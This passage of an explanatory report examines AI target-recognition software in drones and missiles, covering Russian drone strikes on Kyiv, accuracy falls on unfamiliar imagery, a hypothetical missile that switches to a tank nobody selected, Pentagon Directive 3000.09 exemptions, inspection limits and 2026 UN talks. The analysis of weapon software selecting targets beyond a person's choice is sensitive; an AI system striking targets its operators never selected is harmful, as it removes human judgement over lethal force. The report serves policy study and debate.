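Other accounts infer what Russian drones can do from their parts. In 2025 a Ukrainian general said that a version of the Shahed attack drone had a thermal camera and a computer for recognising objects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports of a smaller drone that selected targets without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day in tests. Parts and software can show that a drone could search for a class of object, but they seldom show that it found and attacked one.

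The same uncertainty surrounds the attacks on Kyiv in early December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck the city on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets on their own. The next day a drone hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

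Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that a jammed drone keeps looking for a target while it has fuel or, under another program, strikes wherever it is. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, also reports the second behaviour. Only the first involves recognition, because a drone that dives wherever it happens to be has not selected a target. A hit on a shopping centre could therefore come from a recognition error, a program that ignores what is below, or a deliberate choice by the people who launched the drone.

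### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Published tests give firmer numbers, but for research software rather than the programs in these weapons. Several compare how well the software performs on pictures like its training examples and on pictures from elsewhere.

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained software on U.S. Army infrared video of four types of vehicle in a desert. The training video covered distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres, and they tested the software at those distances and at 3 kilometres. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained software to find vehicles in infrared pictures from drones, mostly 40 to 120 metres up. They then tested it on two unfamiliar collections, one with a similar view and one from only 5 to 20 metres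 up. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) concerns radar, but it directly measures what the software relied on.

| Test | What it measures | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues | Score for finding and naming vehicles | 99.6 | 37.7 |
| Eker and colleagues, similar view | Score for finding vehicles | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| Eker and colleagues, low flight | Score for finding vehicles | 63.3 | 25.6 |
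| *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* | Share of detections that were false | 3% | 76% |
| *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* | Share of vehicles named correctly | 96.8% | 22.8% |

The scores in the first three rows run from 0 to 100 and combine how many vehicles the software finds with how many of its detections are right. Eker and colleagues required a closer fit between the software's box and the vehicle, so their 63.3 is not necessarily worse than the 99.6.

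The software is probably less accurate than its near-perfect score suggests. Each video shows a vehicle driving in a circle, filmed at 30 frames a second. If the training and test frames came from the same videos, many test frames would have been almost identical to ones the software had trained on.

At 3 kilometres, Safdar and colleagues found that the software did worst on pickup trucks, which civilians commonly drive. It found 44 per cent of the pickups, compared with 62 per cent of the T-72 tanks. About 30 per cent of its "T-72" answers were wrong, compared with 72 per cent of its "pickup" answers. The researchers suggest that it did better on the tank because the tank is larger and has a stronger heat signature.

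Distance alone does not easily explain the fall. A vehicle looks only 17 per cent smaller at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, and its apparent size had already varied by a factor of 2.5 in training. The formula given earlier for human observers predicts that a group that recognises 90 per cent of vehicles at 2.5 kilometres should still recognise about 80 per cent at 3. The software's fall is much steeper, though the two measures are not the same. Safdar and colleagues also point to changes in the background and the loss of visible structure.

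The radar study showed that the software had learned to associate each vehicle with the ground it stood on. The researchers blanked out the middle of each old MSTAR picture, vehicle included, and left only a narrow frame of ground. The software still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, about seven times the rate expected from guessing.

On a newer collection, software shown only the background was right 75.6 per cent of the time in the places used for training and 6.9 per cent in new ones. When the researchers removed the background, accuracy in new places rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar ground had been misleading the software. Infrared software could also rely on the background, though this test does not show how often it does.

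Eker and colleagues raised the scores from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3 by adding real infrared pictures from the two unfamiliar collections to the training set. Imitation infrared pictures made from colour photographs produced only part of that gain. A colour photograph does not show whether an engine has been running or how warm the road is, so the imitation may get both wrong.

Weather and time of day change these temperatures too. The desert test included both day and night but only one kind of terrain, so it is a poor guide to performance in snow or rain. CSIS lists snow, rain and fog among the conditions that make cameras less effective in Ukraine.

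The evidence on disguise is weaker still. CSIS says in its summary that AI software counters decoys and camouflage, but later lists both among the most pressing problems for recognition software and human operators. Both sides use inflatable tanks and false artillery. Researchers are still collecting images to measure the problem. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents 3,726 samples of camouflaged vehicles and puts metal and plastic tanks in separate classes. It combines infrared with multispectral and polarization images because each can reveal differences that the others miss. A seeker with only an infrared camera lacks this advantage.

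According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers respond to new disguises by frequently retraining their software on recent pictures from the front. Retraining may restore accuracy for a while, but it also changes the software, so earlier tests no longer measure the version soldiers are using.

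## How recognition software changes who selects the target

With a classical seeker, the operator chooses which object the missile should attack by locking the seeker on it, and hitting anything else is an accident. Recognition software can change this, depending on which of five jobs it does: suggesting targets before the lock, refining the aimpoint, tracking the target through clutter, finding a lost target again, or searching for a class of target after launch.

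### Where the lock still decides

When software suggests targets, the operator still places the lock. The Department of Defense allows this in a semi-autonomous weapon as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. But that decision can become a formality. If one suggestion in ten is wrong and operators reject only one suggestion in a hundred, they catch at most a tenth of the wrong ones. The rejection rate is therefore better evidence of whether the operator or the software is choosing the target than the operator's act of placing the lock.

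Software that refines the aimpoint leaves the choice of target with the operator if the lock covers a single object. But if the operator has boxed two trucks parked side by side, the software chooses between them when it aims at one.

Recognition software used for tracking checks whether the tracked object still looks like a tank. If the software can only reject a poor match, the missile either stays on the chosen tank or loses it. If the software can also move the tracking gate to a better match elsewhere in the picture, it is searching for a target and may switch to another tank.

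When a missile searches for a target after launch, a person has chosen the area and the class of target, but the software picks the object and locks on to it. Finding a lost target again is the hardest task to classify, because a person chose the original object but the software may replace it with another.

### Three tanks and a cloud of smoke

A hypothetical missile has a seeker like Javelin's and software that can resume tracking a target after losing it. Three tanks of the same model drive across the gunner's view, 30 metres apart, at 36 kilometres an hour. The gunner locks the second one and fires. Smoke then hides the column for three seconds and breaks the lock.

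Each tank moves 30 metres in that time, so the third arrives where the second was when the lock broke. A seeker still pointed there detects a tank of the right model and size and starts tracking it. A better program might allow for the second tank's motion and search 30 metres further on. But if the column stopped as soon as the smoke appeared, the first tank is there instead. A class check does not help in either case, because all three tanks are the same model.

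Whether a person selected the third tank depends on what the gunner and leaders decided before launch. If they chose to attack the whole column, then people selected all three tanks and the software only chose among them, because the directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group.

If the gunner had picked out only the second tank, nobody selected the third. The software accepted it because it looked like the second, but that resemblance does not count as a human choice, because under the directive a model of tank is not a specific target group. The two flights could be identical even though a person selected the target in only one of them.

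The gunner may also have had a reason to spare the third tank. Its crew might have been climbing out to surrender, or allies might have been driving it after capturing it. The missile's stored record of the second tank would not include either fact.

When a classical lock slides from a tank to an earth bank, the tracker has no category for either. Here the program misidentified the third tank as the second, partly because of the third tank's class. It was still searching for the second tank, so the error is closer to mistaken identity than to a preference for the third.

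The Pentagon might not count the mistake as an unintended engagement, a term it uses for attacks that hit people or objects the people in charge never meant American forces to attack. A commander may want every hostile tank in the area destroyed, and would welcome the hit on the third tank even though the gunner never chose it. The hit would count as unintended if that tank's crew was surrendering.

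Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A missile without a data link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. That would waste a missile if the whole column was the target, so the gunner would need some way to specify before launch whether the order covered one tank or all three.

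### When a modified missile needs approval

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them for operational use. This requirement also covers existing weapons modified to become autonomous and weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A Maverick with a new search mode would therefore need approval even if pilots still locked nearly every missile themselves. Software that only suggested targets to the pilot would not need this approval.

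An approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if it changes so much that it falls outside what officials reviewed, whether the change is in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. No equivalent rule applies to a semi-autonomous weapon that remains semi-autonomous, so engineers could retrain its recogniser every month without senior review.

They would still have to test it. After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive calls for testers to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states, which should reveal a search mode added by accident.

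The directive's two main definitions overlap, because one depends on what a weapon "can" do and the other on what it is "intended" to do. A missile with a search mode that nobody plans to use fits both. The directive's flow chart resolves this overlap by intention, since it exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

Commanders must get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive did not cover early science and technology work, including field experiments.

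### An exemption that depends on intentions

It makes sense to consider a weapon's intended use, because almost any drone with a camera and a processor could be made to search for targets, and a rule based only on what the hardware can do would cover a large part of a modern arsenal. Pentagon officials are also supposed to put the intended use on record by documenting why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, and the training and manuals should match.

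Outsiders rarely see these documents. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. By 2023 the Pentagon no longer disclosed even that much, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

The 2019 statement was hard to interpret. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no programme had met the conditions for a review or the Pentagon had waived it. Officials could also have avoided a review by describing a weapon that was able to search for targets as one intended only for targets an operator had chosen. There is no public evidence that this had happened by 2019. But Just Security wrote in July 2026 that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

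Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also noted that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would make reporting waivers a duty under US law. This would address only part of the problem, because a weapon that officials have classed as semi-autonomous doesn't need a waiver.

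Another exemption also depends on the weapon's purpose. The 2023 directive lets operator-supervised autonomous weapons defend unmanned vehicles against enemy equipment without senior review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies, which could wander near a formation of enemy tanks and fight it under this exemption, even though tanks usually have people inside.

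### What an inspector could learn

A foreign inspector allowed to examine a missile might not be able to tell whether the operator or the software selects the target, because the same camera and processor can support both tracking a chosen target and searching for one. In search mode the software places the tracking gate instead of the operator, but much of the remaining program can be the same.

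| What the inspector examines | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, fuel and antennas | How long the weapon can search, and whether an operator could intervene | Which software it will carry |
| Camera and processor | Roughly how much detail and computing are available | Whether they serve tracking or searching |
| A copy of the software | Which modes and classes it contains | Whether other missiles carry the same copy |
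| Test flights | How this version behaved on those days | What it does in modes nobody switched on |
| Records of attacks | Whether an operator marked an object before launch | Missing records, and what the operator knew |

The airframe may be the most useful evidence, because no software update can change it. When a missile with a seeker like Javelin's is fired at a target 2,000 metres away, the seeker views a wedge of ground of about 0.035 square kilometres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour and viewing a strip 200 metres wide covers 20 square kilometres in an hour. The inspector could be fairly sure that the missile would be poor at searching, whatever its software, but could not rule out that the drone would search for targets.

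Software is easier to examine on a captured weapon because the owner has no chance to alter it first. Even then, investigators can seldom tell from the code what happened on a particular flight, as with the Russian drones recovered in Ukraine.

A software update can make an inspection out of date within a day. The inspector could keep a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software that changes if the software does. If the fingerprint was different at the next visit, the inspector would know that somebody had changed the program, but not whether the change corrected a fault or added a search mode.

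American policy requires testers to confirm that the autonomy software in a weapon with AI can be rapidly reprogrammed. For weapons that go through senior review, officials must also check that engineers could quickly correct unintended behaviour. These requirements are sensible for safety, but they make a single inspection less informative because the software can be changed afterwards.

### Logs, mode locks, tests and declarations

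In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, let people intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safes for manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

A log of the three-tank case could show which tank the gunner boxed, when the lock broke and what the seeker followed afterwards. It would need little storage, since a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, recorded 30 times a second at one byte per pixel, comes to 1.7 megabytes over a 14-second flight. But the missile destroys the log on impact. The launcher could keep the picture from the moment of lock, which would prove that the gunner chose the second tank but would not show the switch to the third. Recording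 the switch would require a radio link, which an enemy could jam or detect.

It is also unclear what a record of "logic" would contain for trained recognition software. The log can store scores for each object in the picture, but these do not show why one tank scored higher than another. The log would belong to the armed force whose conduct was in question.

A mode lock would prevent a missile from searching unless someone had unlocked that function. This could stop a unit from using the mode by mistake or without permission. It would reassure a foreign government much less, because the missile's owner could unlock the whole stock in a war. Leaving out the recogniser would be more convincing, but the missile would lose the check on the target's class that can stop its lock from drifting onto a bush.

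Testers could stage the three-tank case and count how often the missile picks the wrong tank when it resumes tracking. They would need about 300 trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens less than once in 100 times. Simulations make that many trials affordable, but the result holds only for scenes like the simulated ones, and a software update may require a new series of trials. The Senate bill would give much of this work to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

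A government could instead declare what its weapon does, for example that the missile never resumes tracking after losing a target. A captured missile or a filmed attack could disprove such a declaration, though confirming it would be hard. But an enemy would also learn from it that smoke defeats the missile, so governments would probably keep their declarations vague.

These measures could help a government control its own weapons, especially if it tested every update and kept the records. A foreign inspector would depend on that government's cooperation for nearly all of them.

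### Fewer mistakes, or a different chooser

Some people expect better recognition to save lives. President Trump's 2026 order on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, argues that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The strongest support for this view comes from human errors such as the attack on the British Warriors in 1991.

Others object that the software takes over the choice of target. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike. On this view, a person should have to decide on each attack and answer for it, even if software would make fewer errors.

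Both sides can be right about the same weapon. Suppose crews misidentify ten of every 100 vehicles when working alone, but only four with software suggestions. The software has prevented six mistakes, but if the crews now accept nearly every suggestion, it is also selecting most of the targets.

Separating the five jobs resolves much of the disagreement. A better aimpoint, or a check that can only reject a wrong object, makes the missile more likely to hit what the person chose, so critics of autonomous weapons have little reason to oppose either. Their objection is strongest where the software searches for a class of target, because no person has chosen the particular object to be hit.

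The claim that the software makes fewer mistakes than crews also needs evidence from the places where forces would use it, because published tests show that accuracy falls steeply on unfamiliar pictures. Any flaw in the software is also present in every copy. A thousand crews who each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making a mistake will make about 50 mistakes, scattered over many places. A thousand missiles with the same flaw in recognising snow-covered trucks, for example, could perform better than the crews all summer and then all fail when it first snows.

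### The American directive in December 2026

Trump's memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. No revised text appears to have become public by 5 December, so the January 2023 version is still the best available guide to American policy.

The memorandum does not change the definitions. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody could do that for a fire-and-forget missile in flight, although the memorandum may allow for action before launch or after the attack. It also calls for contracts or other measures to stop companies from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to an AI system that American forces depend on. Those measures would let the government control updates but would not give outsiders a way to check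 them.

The order put a policy document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls relatively obscure at the centre of a debate in Washington. Some of the unease came from earlier events. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

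Analysts disagree about how far the definitions need to change. CSIS wants "autonomous weapon system" to cover targeting software as well as the drone or missile that carries the warhead. This would matter for operator-locked weapons because a command system could choose a tank and pass it to a missile that locks on before launch. The missile would only follow the lock, and software elsewhere would have selected the target. The title of a Just Security article calls for an update to the definitions rather than an overhaul.

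The CSIS paper also shows how imprecise the current terms are. It says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that handles everything itself, from route planning to the strike. Later it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" is the lower standard.

Congress may settle some of this. The Senate committee's bill would write the existing review process into law and set out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, a phrase the directive uses without clearly defining it. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues in updating the directive, but would give it more freedom. In the summer, the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would win final passage.

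The Pentagon has been quicker to organise its autonomous forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants this new command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The United Nations talks

Countries hold talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement.

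Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the elements a week later in a speech recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. They also require that users be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. In den Bosch did not say how the description would treat a missile that loses track of one tank and starts tracking another.

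The elements do not commit anyone to a treaty, because the group's mandate was to write them without deciding their legal form. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement.

Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control. Under that approach, one government could treat the resumed lock as human selection while another treated it as a decision by the software. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding agreement. Of these, 70 are among the convention's 128 parties, but adopting an agreement there takes more than a majority.

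The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, reports that Austria, Brazil and five other countries pushed for a binding treaty to be negotiated within a year. An all-night session ended on 21 November without agreement on such a treaty. The conference instead told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

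News reports described this outcome differently. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) presents it as an agreement with a target date, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stresses the lack of a firm commitment. Both are accurate, since the parties agreed to work on a text but not to make it binding. The reports also differ on who was responsible. The Guardian's report focuses on Russia's objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well.
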